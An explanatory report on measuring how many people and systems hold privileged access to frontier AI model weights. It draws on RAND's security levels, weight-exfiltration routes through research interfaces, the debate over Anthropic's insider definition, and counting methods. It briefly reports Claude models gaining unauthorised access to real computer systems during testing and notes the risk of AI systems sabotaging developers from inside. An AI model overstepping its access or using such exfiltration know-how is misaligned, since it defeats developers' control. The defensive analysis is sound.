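# Measuring who holds privileged access to frontier model weights

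## Why count the people and systems that can reach a model's weights?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, when computers repeatedly adjust them against a large body of text or other data. The developer stores the final numbers in a set of files. Those files, together with the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers turn an input into an output), are enough to run the model on any suitable computers. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, uses "model" for this trained artefact and "system" for what results when a developer integrates the model into something larger. The distinction matters for theft because some of the safeguards around a chatbot, such as the monitoring of what users ask, belong to the system, and a thief who takes only the model can run it without them.

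*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, puts the weights of frontier models (those at or beyond the most advanced level of their time) in the terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, fills two terabytes. Transferring that much data takes time and shows up in network traffic, which helps defenders. But versions of models that keep only 4 bits per weight still perform decently, so RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief would take the smaller version, which in this example is half a terabyte and fits on a pocket drive.

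Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (fragments of words). In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, explains that thieves can avoid the developer's monitoring by running the model on other machines, and can remove the refusals the developer trained into it by training it a little further.

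The developer also cannot take stolen weights back. The owner of a leaked password can change it so that the stolen one stops working, but a stolen copy of the weights keeps working as well as the original. Anyone who holds the copy can copy it again, and the developer's updates do not reach it. Releasing a better model does not help much either. Nevo's main worry was abuse, and a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one is released.

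RAND counts one clear case, and possibly a second, of a developer permanently losing control of a leading model. The better-known case is Meta's Llama in 2023. Nevo considered it a poor test of security because Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway. As he understood it, one person with access to the weights posted them.

### The vocabulary of access control

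An *identity* is any person, software account or machine that a computer system can recognise and give permissions to. A researcher's login is an identity, and so is the account a program uses to fetch the weights when it starts. An *entitlement* is a permission that an identity has, such as permission to read the folder where the weights are stored.

Administrators usually grant entitlements to a *group* or a *role* rather than to one person at a time. A group might be everyone on the training team, and new members get its permissions when they join. A role, such as "storage administrator", gives a fixed set of permissions to whoever holds it. This saves work but makes it harder to count the people with access, because a single line in the permission records may cover forty of them.

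*Privileged access* is the ability to read, copy or alter the weights, or to change the controls that protect them. An administrator who has no permission to open the files but could grant it to anyone therefore has privileged access.

*Least privilege* is the rule that every identity should hold only the entitlements its work requires. An engineer who maintains the billing page should have no permissions on the weights. To apply the rule, a security team has to know who holds what, so RAND asks them to track which individuals, devices, services, roles and processes have access to which resources, and to keep removing permissions that nobody needs any more. A team that does this already has most of what it needs for a count.

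*Multi-party authorisation* requires at least two people to approve an action. If an engineer wants to copy the full weights to a new data centre, for example, RAND recommends that several people approve that particular copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. A dishonest engineer then cannot make the copy alone, as long as the software has no override that skips the second approval.

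A *key risk indicator* is a regularly reported number meant to show when a risk is rising. A bank might report each month what share of its borrowers missed a payment, because missed payments tend to come before defaults. The number of identities with privileged access to the weights could serve the same purpose. Thefts of frontier weights are rare, or at least rarely discovered, so a developer that relies on a theft to reveal its exposure will learn about it too late.

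### Two risks in every holder

The first reason to count is that each person with access is a potential insider threat, who might copy the weights for money, under threat or out of conviction. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many threats, but they generally agreed that this one was significant and deserved serious effort. Loyalty offers less protection than employers tend to assume, because recruiters can lie. RAND describes how a foreign intelligence service can pose as anyone and fit its story to the target. For example, it could pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast.

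Nevo made a rough calculation of the risk that an insider leaks a model's weights. If *n* people can each read the full weights, and each independently stays honest with probability *p*, the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − *p*ⁿ. With 50 people, each 98% likely to stay honest, the chance that all of them do is about 36% (Nevo said 37%), so the chance of a leak is about 64%. He doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much trust. He said that hundreds of people had access in 2024, even at the companies he considered most careful.

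| People who can read the full weights | Chance of a leak if each is 98% trustworthy | Chance of a leak if each is 99.9% trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 26% |

Nobody has measured the 98% trust figure, and the calculation leaves out how long people must stay honest. Nevo himself called it somewhat simplistic. It also assumes that people act independently, which is doubtful because a single bribery campaign or grievance can sway several colleagues. The formula is still useful for showing how risk changes with the number of people. When the total risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to that number, so halving the list roughly halves the risk. At 99.9% trust, going from 50 people to 25 lowers the chance of a leak from about 5% to about 2.5%. Once a leak is close to certain, the same cut achieves much less. At 98% trust, going from 300 people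 to 150 lowers the chance only from 99.8% to about 95%.

The second reason is that every identity with access is an account that an outsider could take over, even if its owner is loyal. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords. Attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on one employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. They recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. Attacks of this general kind are cheap. RAND mentions a $400-a-month subscription service that sends deceptive emails and can defeat common forms of two-step login. It also describes how Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung with similar tricks.

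Because of this second risk, the count has to include software as well as staff. A program that loads the weights cannot be bribed, but it proves its identity with a password or digital key, and people leave those where others can find them. One scan that RAND cites found dozens of working administrator keys for Amazon's cloud service inside publicly available software packages.

The two risks are also connected. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, October 2026) describes an alleged recording attempt at OpenAI, which researchers took as evidence that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Eavesdropping rarely yields a terabyte file, but according to RAND it can yield passwords, keys or material for blackmail. Each of those is useful only against someone who has access worth exploiting, so a shorter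 list of people with access leaves an eavesdropper fewer targets.

The main weakness of a bare count is that it treats all holders alike. Ten engineers who can copy the files unobserved are a greater danger than a hundred who can only send the model questions and read its answers. Nevo pointed out that, in a sense, every user of a public chatbot has access to the weights, through an interface so narrow that it gives almost nothing away. He wanted developers to build a similarly narrow interface for their own staff, because hundreds of employees need the weights for their work and a developer can cut the list only so far. Supervision also matters. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of the cases in which employees were convicted of taking data, people around them had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A colleague's warning helps only if someone is there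 to act on it, which a headcount doesn't show.

A count also leaves out attacks that do not use an authorised identity. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories, including unknown software flaws, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. The number of authorised people is mostly relevant to two of the nine categories, stolen credentials and the recruitment of insiders.

### RAND's study and its five security levels

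RAND's team interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the study's conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. For each suggested method of attack, the team looked for evidence that it had succeeded in the real world. The experts then scored each method's feasibility from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, and the team revised the scores over several rounds and at in-person workshops. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion, and the team doesn't claim that every expert agreed with them.

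From this work RAND derived five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level can hold off:

- **SL1** can probably stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- **SL2** can probably stop most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target and will spend only moderate effort on any one of them.
- **SL3** can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
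- **SL4** can probably stop most routine operations by the world's leading state hacking groups, which can each run more than a hundred of them a year.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

RAND's scheme doesn't cover insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A developer can therefore meet the SL2 benchmark and still be open to theft by its own staff. RAND considers cutting the number of people with authorised access a critical part of reaching SL3. This reduces the risk from insiders and also from outsiders posing as employees, who have fewer people with access to impersonate. RAND also suggests numerical limits for some kinds of access, though its experts disagreed sharply about them.

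The study is stronger on terminology than on numbers. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND presents the levels as a way to calibrate and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

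### Limited access as a public promise

By the time RAND published, some developers had promised to restrict access. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The third of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", a programme to detect insider threats, and a secure environment for storing and working with the weights.

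This commitment follows the principle of least privilege but doesn't limit how many people can have access. A company where 300 jobs require access can give it to 300 people and still comply. The wording refers to people's jobs and doesn't mention software accounts, machines or backups. It applied only to the unreleased weights of models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

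The promise became vaguer as more companies made it. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by sixteen organisations including Samsung, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The copy in the document archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the heading of the 2023 commitment almost word for word, saying that signatories will invest in "insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". A later clause adds "robust security controls" for unreleased weights. But the text omits the 2023 sentence about limiting access to people whose jobs require it, so a company that signed only in Seoul never explicitly promised to keep the number of people with access small.

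The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more organisations joined in February 2025. A survey by the AI evaluation group METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted four later signatories. It also counted twelve companies that had published the safety policies promised in Seoul. The signatories also agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. A developer could cite either exception to avoid publishing its access count, but it would still have agreed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government.

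## What counts as access to model weights?

Access to a model's weights comes in degrees. A customer who asks a chatbot a question uses the weights without seeing them, while an engineer who sets up a new data centre may copy them all. The forms of access below are ordered from weakest to strongest. The middle ones come from RAND's recommendations for SL3, the security level at which a developer can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

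| Rung | What the holder can do | What the holder could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Send the model questions and read its answers | Answers, which can help to train an imitation |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Train the model further without seeing the weights | Answers from an altered model, perhaps one that no longer refuses |
| Running code with limited output | Run any program on the weights, on a machine that lets little data out | A small fraction of the weights each year |
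| Working on an isolated network | Handle the weights freely on computers with no outside connection | Whatever fits in memory or on paper |
| Reading the files | Open the files from an ordinary work computer | The full weights |
| Making new copies | Put full copies on other machines | The full weights, in a copy that may look legitimate |
| Administering the controls | Grant permissions, change rules, switch off logs | Anything the administrator chooses to unlock |

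Privileged access starts at the level where people run their own code. Fine-tuning by a customer does not count, even though it changes weights, because it produces an altered version of the model and leaves the original unchanged.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses "privileged access" differently, to mean the use of a company's internal models by its staff or by AI systems. By that definition, a researcher who only chats with an unreleased model has privileged access, so a count could be many times larger than a count of people who can read the weights.

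### Using the model without seeing the weights

Someone who can only query a model sees only its answers. A rival with enough answers can train a second model to imitate the first (a technique called distillation), so RAND asks developers to watch for accounts that send unusual numbers of queries. RAND also suggests a rate limit for each account. It estimates that at 100 tokens per second, extracting all the weights through queries would probably take months.

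A model's answers alone can be dangerous if the developer has turned off its filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software query a model. The flaw exposed Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. Nobody took any weights, so a count of people able to copy the files would not have reflected this risk.

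Other users have permission for unfiltered access. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 risk report that one life-sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from the real-time filters. A few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting US government staff with security clearances, who use a separate product.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. The customer uploads the examples, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer then queries the result. The customer never handles the weights but may end up with a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards might be unable to pass their tests if untrusted users could fine-tune a model without moderation. But the altered model stays on the developer's machines,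 so the developer can monitor its use and shut it off, which it could not do if a thief had the weights.

### RAND's three interface designs

Researchers need more access than this because they look inside a model, change how it learns and try to find out why it fails, and much of that work involves the weights directly. Yet at SL3, RAND would stop even authorised staff from opening the files, because anyone who can read them can easily copy them. It proposes a hardened interface instead, which is software that lets people use the weights but makes them hard to copy. RAND offers three designs, which security teams can reject or add to.

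The first design gives staff only functions that the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. One takes text and returns the model's answer. For training, RAND proposes two functions that pass data forward and backward through the model while the weights stay in place. One takes a piece of text in numerical form, runs it through the model and returns the output of the final layer. The researcher works out how that output should change, and the other function takes this correction and returns the matching correction for the input.

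Checking that a function doesn't copy the files is not enough, because the function may still let someone extract the weights. RAND's example is a function that returns a single weight, given its position in the model. One weight is useless to a thief, but the function accepts any position, so a short program can request every weight in turn. At a million requests a second, it would extract a trillion-weight model in under twelve days.

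A function that returns the model's *loss* has the same flaw if researchers may write the formula for it. The loss is a single number that normally measures how wrong the model's answer was. A dishonest researcher could write a formula that returns the first weight, then change it to return the second. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a function could reveal over unlimited calls. At SL4, RAND wants developers to keep looking for new attacks on these interfaces.

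In the second design, researchers may run any code on the weights, but the machine strictly limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests a limit of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. In its example, a server receives code and data through one connection and returns results through another, at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That is 3.5 gigabytes a year, or about 0.7% of a trillion-weight model stored compactly in half a terabyte. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes controls on outgoing bandwidth based on the same idea.

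RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to copy out half a terabyte, but fifty working together, or one intruder in control of fifty accounts, would need ten months. RAND recommends a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota and gives 50 as an example. But fifty full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, far more than 1% of the weights, so the quotas are safe only if there is also a cap on the total.

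A thief may not need the whole model either. Many models divide their work among specialised parts, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume the useful portion is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. For a two-terabyte model, that means planning for the theft of 200 gigabytes, which the fifty accounts could steal in four months.

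In the third design, engineers work on the weights without restriction, but on computers not connected to any other network. The developer disables USB ports and wireless links, and security staff keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room. Engineers can still take out what they remember or carry on paper, but that is tiny compared with the weights. RAND considers this design promising for the most flexible work, though it is expensive and hard to scale. It also depends on finding every hidden device, since a single smuggled drive could hold the whole model. For that reason, the isolated network ranks above limited output on the ladder, and RAND would let fewer people use it.

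Much existing software fits none of the three designs. RAND points out that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give users the full weights. A developer that still relies on such tools may have more people who can read the weights than its managers realise. Anthropic's (2026) online policy history includes an October 2024 plan to provide "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights".

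### Reading, copying and administering

Anyone who can read the files from an ordinary work computer can take the whole model, but permission to make new copies is still worth counting separately. Someone with only read access breaks a rule by copying the files and may set off an alarm, while an extra copy made by someone whose job includes copying can look like routine work. Each copy also gives more people potential access to the weights, such as the staff of the data centre that receives it. At SL2, RAND tolerates untracked copies on the internal network as long as the same security rules cover them. At SL3, it wants the weights kept in a small number of centrally managed places where researchers cannot make their own copies.

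Administrators who manage access controls can give themselves access to the weights, and those who also control the logs can delete the evidence. They belong at the highest level of access, even if none of them appears in a record of who has read the weights.

### Hard cases

A job title often doesn't show what access someone has to the weights. An engineer who maintains the inference code, which loads the weights and produces answers, may have no permission to open the weight files. But her code does, and a few extra lines could send the weights elsewhere. RAND therefore counts work on such code, and on configuration files that affect security, as a sensitive interaction in the same class as direct access to the weights. If the engineer can put a change into use alone, she should be counted with the people who can read the files. If a second person must approve the change and no override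 exists, she would need an accomplice or a careless reviewer to get the weights. Her access depends on a short chain of permissions, and longer chains are harder to spot.

Developers store the weights in encrypted form, so an administrator who holds the encryption key still needs a copy of the files. With the key, though, they can turn any stray backup into a working model. RAND recommends that developers keep these keys on dedicated machines, as they would the weights. An administrator who also decides which accounts may use the key controls access for everyone else and belongs on the top rung.

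A technician at a cloud company may have no account with the developer but can still access a host, a machine that stores the weights or loads them into memory. Encryption protects the weights on disk and in transit, but an ordinary host decrypts them before it runs the model, so a skilled technician might be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing, a set of hardware protections for data in use, could prevent this. If it works as intended, the technician might be able to do little more than switch the machine off. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

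An executive may have no permission to access the weights but be able to order it. A rule that two people must approve a copy offers little protection if both report to the person who wants it. A count of current permissions omits this executive, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers staff who "might reasonably obtain" access. The simplest solution is to list such people separately, at the highest level of access they could order for themselves.

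An outside evaluator who tests a model through the developer's interface only queries it, though sometimes with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately left their cyber safeguards off for testing, and a mistake in a third party's test environment let the models reach the internet. Such accidents can happen even when no one outside the company can read the weights. But if a developer sent the weights to an evaluator's machines, the people who run those machines would move to the upper rungs.

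### Anthropic's definition of an insider

The technician and the executive are central to a public dispute about Anthropic's security promises. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 Security Standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic left out state programmes that specifically target it and about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing.

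A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrowed Anthropic's promise of robust controls. It excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined by their access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who can always get into the "systems that process model weights", or who may ask to be let in temporarily. A basic insider, whom the promise still covered, "does not have persistent or time-limited access" to those systems.

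The two definitions overlap, because someone who could request access but has none today meets both. Anthropic also didn't explain what it means for a system to process the weights. The phrase might cover only the few people who log in to the servers that run the model, or everyone whose code runs there.

Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It described the change as minor, and later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. To explain the change, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cites two dangers at this level. The first was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to help make weapons. Anthropic thought a widely shared jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. The second was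 that AI systems might sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft. Anthropic added that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. The changelog doesn't give that number, although the argument depends on it.

### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Anthropic promised to protect its model weights against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at its partners. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka (2025) argued that the company was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their customers, so Habryka inferred that many of their ordinary data centres hold the weights. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a corporate espionage team could get almost unlimited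 physical access to the machines. The team might, for example, alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that one of the three companies has a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He was bothered that Anthropic, as he saw it, was not keeping a specific promise it had made.

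Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else. He couldn't comment on particular partners. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the May 2025 change had put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He read "insider" as covering people with authorised access whoever employs them, citing a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and that a company already has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners.

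The policy's wording favours Habryka here. Anthropic attached its footnote to the phrase "internal employees" and dealt with partners' data centres in a separate clause, which requires the company to document how models there will meet the same criteria. RAND's usage also tends to support him. A participant in the discussion searched RAND's 2024 study and found that nearly every passage on insider threats mentions only employees, though the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)" could include others.

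The two readings lead to very different numbers. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka was counting everyone with physical or digital access to the machines, which is close to what the footnote describes, while Karnofsky was counting people with permission to access the weights. Karnofsky admitted that even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the policy was worded as it was.

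Karnofsky's clarification meant that Anthropic's promise covered most cloud technicians after all. If insiders are people with authorised access, a technician without authorisation is an ordinary attacker, and Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against most of those. Karnofsky agreed that such technicians were in scope and had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

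The remaining question was technical and concerned what someone with physical access can do. One commenter pointed to Nitro, the system behind Amazon's cloud servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its own staff can reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical attacks, and said most of those measures were not yet standard practice. Nobody in the discussion offered a test of the machines that hold Claude's weights, so whether Anthropic met its standard remains unresolved.

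Another commenter argued that if a large share of the technical staff count as sophisticated insiders, a company that is not secure against them will struggle to be secure against a criminal who has stolen their passwords. This problem would exist even if every insider worked for Anthropic.

### Later versions of the policy

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the policy on this point. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, does not define an insider. In an appendix, Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. However, Anthropic still made an exception for some insiders in its February 2026 risk report, where it stated that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights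 of its ASL-3 models, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing".

Version 3.4 makes a more demanding recommendation for models that could automate AI research. Developers of such models should be able to show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would apply to all employees and contractors, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation if others do not. In its own plans, it uses "insiders" to mean AI systems as well as people, and it intends to monitor both for worrying behaviour.

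The claim that "60 people have access to the weights" therefore can't be interpreted until the developer states which level of access it means and whom it counts. RAND distinguishes levels of access by proposing separate limits for people who run code with limited output, people who use an isolated network and people who can make copies. The dispute over Anthropic's footnote shows why the developer also needs to state whom it counts, since a single definition produced estimates ranging from 50 people to 3,000. An auditor could check a statement such as "60 employees and contractors can read the unencrypted files, and nobody at our cloud provider can".

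## How should permanent and temporary human access be counted?

*Standing access* to a model's weights is permission to open them at any time until someone removes that permission. A *just-in-time grant* is permission that a person has to request each time and that expires after a set period, such as a few hours. An *eligible person* is anyone who may request such a grant, whether or not they have one now.

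At a fictional developer, 12 people have standing privileged access to the weights. Another 60 may request four-hour grants, which software approves automatically. In a 30-day month, 20 of those 60 receive 45 grants between them. The developer could truthfully report that 12, 32 or 72 people have access. The first figure includes only the standing holders, the second adds the 20 who received grants, and the third also adds the 40 who could have requested one but didn't.

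### From permission records to a list of people

The security team first chooses the level of access to count and the date or month the count will cover. It then exports the entitlements from every system that can grant access to the weights. These systems usually include the storage service that holds the files, the key manager that decrypts them, the deployment tool and the tool that issues just-in-time grants. If the team left out the just-in-time tool, it would miss most of the eligible people, because they don't appear in the storage permissions until they receive a grant.

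Many lines in the export name a group, which can itself contain other groups. For example, a group with permission to read the weights might contain the training team, which might contain a group of contractors. The team doing the count replaces each group with its members and repeats this until only individual accounts remain. The software that does this has to track which groups it has already opened, or it will loop forever when two groups contain each other. It should also record every route by which an account gained access, because an account with two routes counts once but keeps its access if only one route is removed.

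Next, the team matches accounts to people. Good security practice often gives one person several accounts. In an undated description of how it protects its administrators, Microsoft recommends a separate account for administrative work, with no mailbox that could receive phishing emails. In its most isolated environment, administrators have a different identity for each service, so an engineer who runs three services there would have four accounts, including the everyday one. An archived Microsoft page reports that, out of roughly 285,000 identities, about 10,000 on-premises accounts and 400 cloud accounts belonged to users who needed elevated access. These roughly 10,400 accounts may belong to fewer people, since one employee might have an account of each kind.

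Shared accounts cause the opposite error, an undercount. *Enforcing Zero Standing Access*, a Microsoft white paper (Kumar and Shin, 2018), describes older products that let administrators check out a shared privileged account when they need it. A dozen people can use one such account, and an investigator has to cross-reference several logs to find out who did what. The count should include everyone who is allowed to check out the account. RAND prohibits account sharing even at SL1, its lowest security level, so a shared account that can reach the weights is also a security problem.

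Personnel records help match accounts to people. At Microsoft 365, a change in these records triggers a change in access. When an employee moves to another team, Microsoft sets an expiry date on the access that person may request, and the new manager has to approve any extension. When someone leaves, the system disables their account on their last day. Any account that matches nobody in the personnel records needs an explanation. It may belong to software, which the developer counts separately, or to someone who left.

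A privileged account may also belong to a contractor. A contracting firm's staff might appear only in the firm's own records, so the team has to ask the sponsor of each contractor account for the name of the person using it. If six of the firm's employees can log in, the list needs all six names rather than one entry for the firm.

A *break-glass account* is an emergency account that a company keeps in case its normal login or approval system fails. It has no single owner, so the team should count the people who can obtain its password or key. If an engineer can open the safe that holds the password or key alone, that engineer has standing access, even if nobody has opened the safe in years. If two people have to open it together, the developer should list them separately from people who can open it alone.

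Finally, the team compares its list with the access logs. RAND asks for a log of which account accessed the weights and when, and from SL2 onwards it wants the log stored so that nobody can edit past entries. Someone in the log but not on the list may have lost access before the export or used a route the team missed. Someone on the list who never appears in the log may not need access.

The comparison works only if the logs identify who was acting. In a February 2025 description of its cloud service, Google distinguishes between actions by humans, actions by services and impersonation of services. Without the last category, an employee who used a service's identity would look like software and be left out of the count of people. Even a good log doesn't show access routes that nobody has used.

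### How a just-in-time grant works

A person usually has to become eligible for temporary access before requesting it. In the process described on Microsoft's archived page, an employee asks for a role, their manager and the service's owner both approve, and an administrator marks the employee as eligible. The role stays inactive until the employee requests it for a limited time. The employee must then use an authorised device in an authorised location and prove their identity in more than one way.

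Microsoft 365 handles such requests through a system named Lockbox. To receive a grant, according to Microsoft, an engineer must:

- meet the requirements for an account on the service team
- belong to the Lockbox role that matches the work
- ask for no more than the maximum time
- give a legitimate business reason
- stay within their own area of work
- get a manager's approval

Lockbox revokes the access when the time runs out, and it logs both the request and what the engineer did. Microsoft also bars its staff from holding any combination of roles that would let them approve their own actions. An ordinary service-team account can't request privileged access until its owner joins a suitable role, so only members of those roles are eligible, not everyone with an account.

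Google has a similar system for its production environment, the machines and software that run its live services. As Google described it in June 2024, "eligible membership" of a production role replaces permanent membership. An eligible employee asks for temporary membership and gives a reason, another authorised employee approves the request, and the grant typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the employee must cite an ongoing emergency. Google's security team later reviews every grant for the most critical services.

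Even in an emergency, nobody at Google can get into those critical services without another person's approval, unless the normal route has failed and locked Google out. For lockouts, the company keeps special keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records a full transcript of any session that uses them. A developer should enter each use of such an override in its grant log, with a start time, an end time and a name. Otherwise, the monthly figures might omit the most powerful access of the month.

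RAND's rule for access to the weights at SL3 is that "no one has persistent access". The fictional developer's 12 standing holders all break this rule. RAND gives the example of permissions that people must renew periodically, but it doesn't say how often. A developer that renewed everyone's permissions once a year could claim to comply, even though its staff would have the same access as before on any given day.

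RAND's other example is letting staff view code through a web page instead of downloading it. An engineer who has downloaded the code still has it after the permission ends, and someone who copies the weights during a four-hour grant still has them after the grant ends.

### Four measures

The different headcounts are useful for different purposes, and a fourth measure, person-hours, adds the length of time for which people have access.

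| Measure | What it counts | Fictional developer |
|---|---|---|
| Standing holders | People whose access works without a request on the day of the count | 12 |
| People who held access | Everyone who had standing access or a grant at any time in the month | 12 + 20 = 32 |
| Eligible people, with standing holders | Everyone who has standing access or may request a grant | 12 + 60 = 72 |
| Person-hours of access | The hours for which each person had access, added up | 8,640 + 180 = 8,820 |

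Standing holders have access day and night, so the fictional developer's 12 standing holders account for 12 × 24 × 30 = 8,640 person-hours in a 30-day month. The 45 temporary grants of four hours each add 180. The measure counts all the time when access was available, not only the time when someone used it, because a thief with a holder's password could use the access while the holder was asleep.

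The total is the number of hours in the month for which each person had access, summed over everyone in the count. When two grants to the same person overlap, the shared hours count once. A grant that runs into the next month is split between the two months. The figure of 180 assumes that no one at the fictional developer had overlapping grants, and that no grant ran into the next month or ended early.

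Dividing the person-hours by the 720 hours in the month gives an average of 12.25 people with access at any moment. A single export is a poor way to count temporary access. The grants cover at most 180 of the 720 hours, so an export at a random moment has at least a 75% chance of finding none of them. Someone who ran one export a month would usually report 12 people and miss the other 20.

Standing holders are the people whose stolen passwords would give a thief immediate access. If the weights leaked during the month, investigators would start with the 32 people who had access at some point that month. A foreign intelligence service looking for someone to bribe would consider all 72, since any of them could obtain access. Anthropic's 2025 definition of a sophisticated insider was equally broad.

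Person-hours are most useful for risks that could occur at any time, such as a mistake or a brief infection of someone's computer. But the total does not reflect how many people share the hours. The fictional developer's 180 temporary hours could come from 20 people who need access occasionally or almost entirely from one person who takes two grants every working day. The number of eligible people could also grow from 60 to 600 without adding any person-hours, if the new people never requested access. A developer that published only its person-hours could therefore hide a large increase in the number of people worth bribing.

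### Writing the measure down

Two analysts who follow slightly different rules can get different numbers from the same records. Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024), in *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend documenting each measure in a standard format so that others can repeat it. A specification for the fictional developer could look like this:

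| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Weights-access-01 |
| Goal | Restrict privileged access to people whose work requires it |
| Scope | Employees, contractors and anyone who can obtain an emergency credential; software accounts excluded |
| Measure | Number of people who held privileged access during the month, shown beside the other three measures |
| Type | Implementation |
| Formula | Standing holders plus people who received a grant, each person counted once |
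| Target | No standing holders, following RAND's rule |
| Evidence | Dated exports, expanded groups, the grant log and a list of unexplained mismatches |
| Frequency | Continuous logging of grants, weekly export of entitlements, monthly report |
| Information owner | The manager of the access system |
| Information collector | A security analyst in another department |
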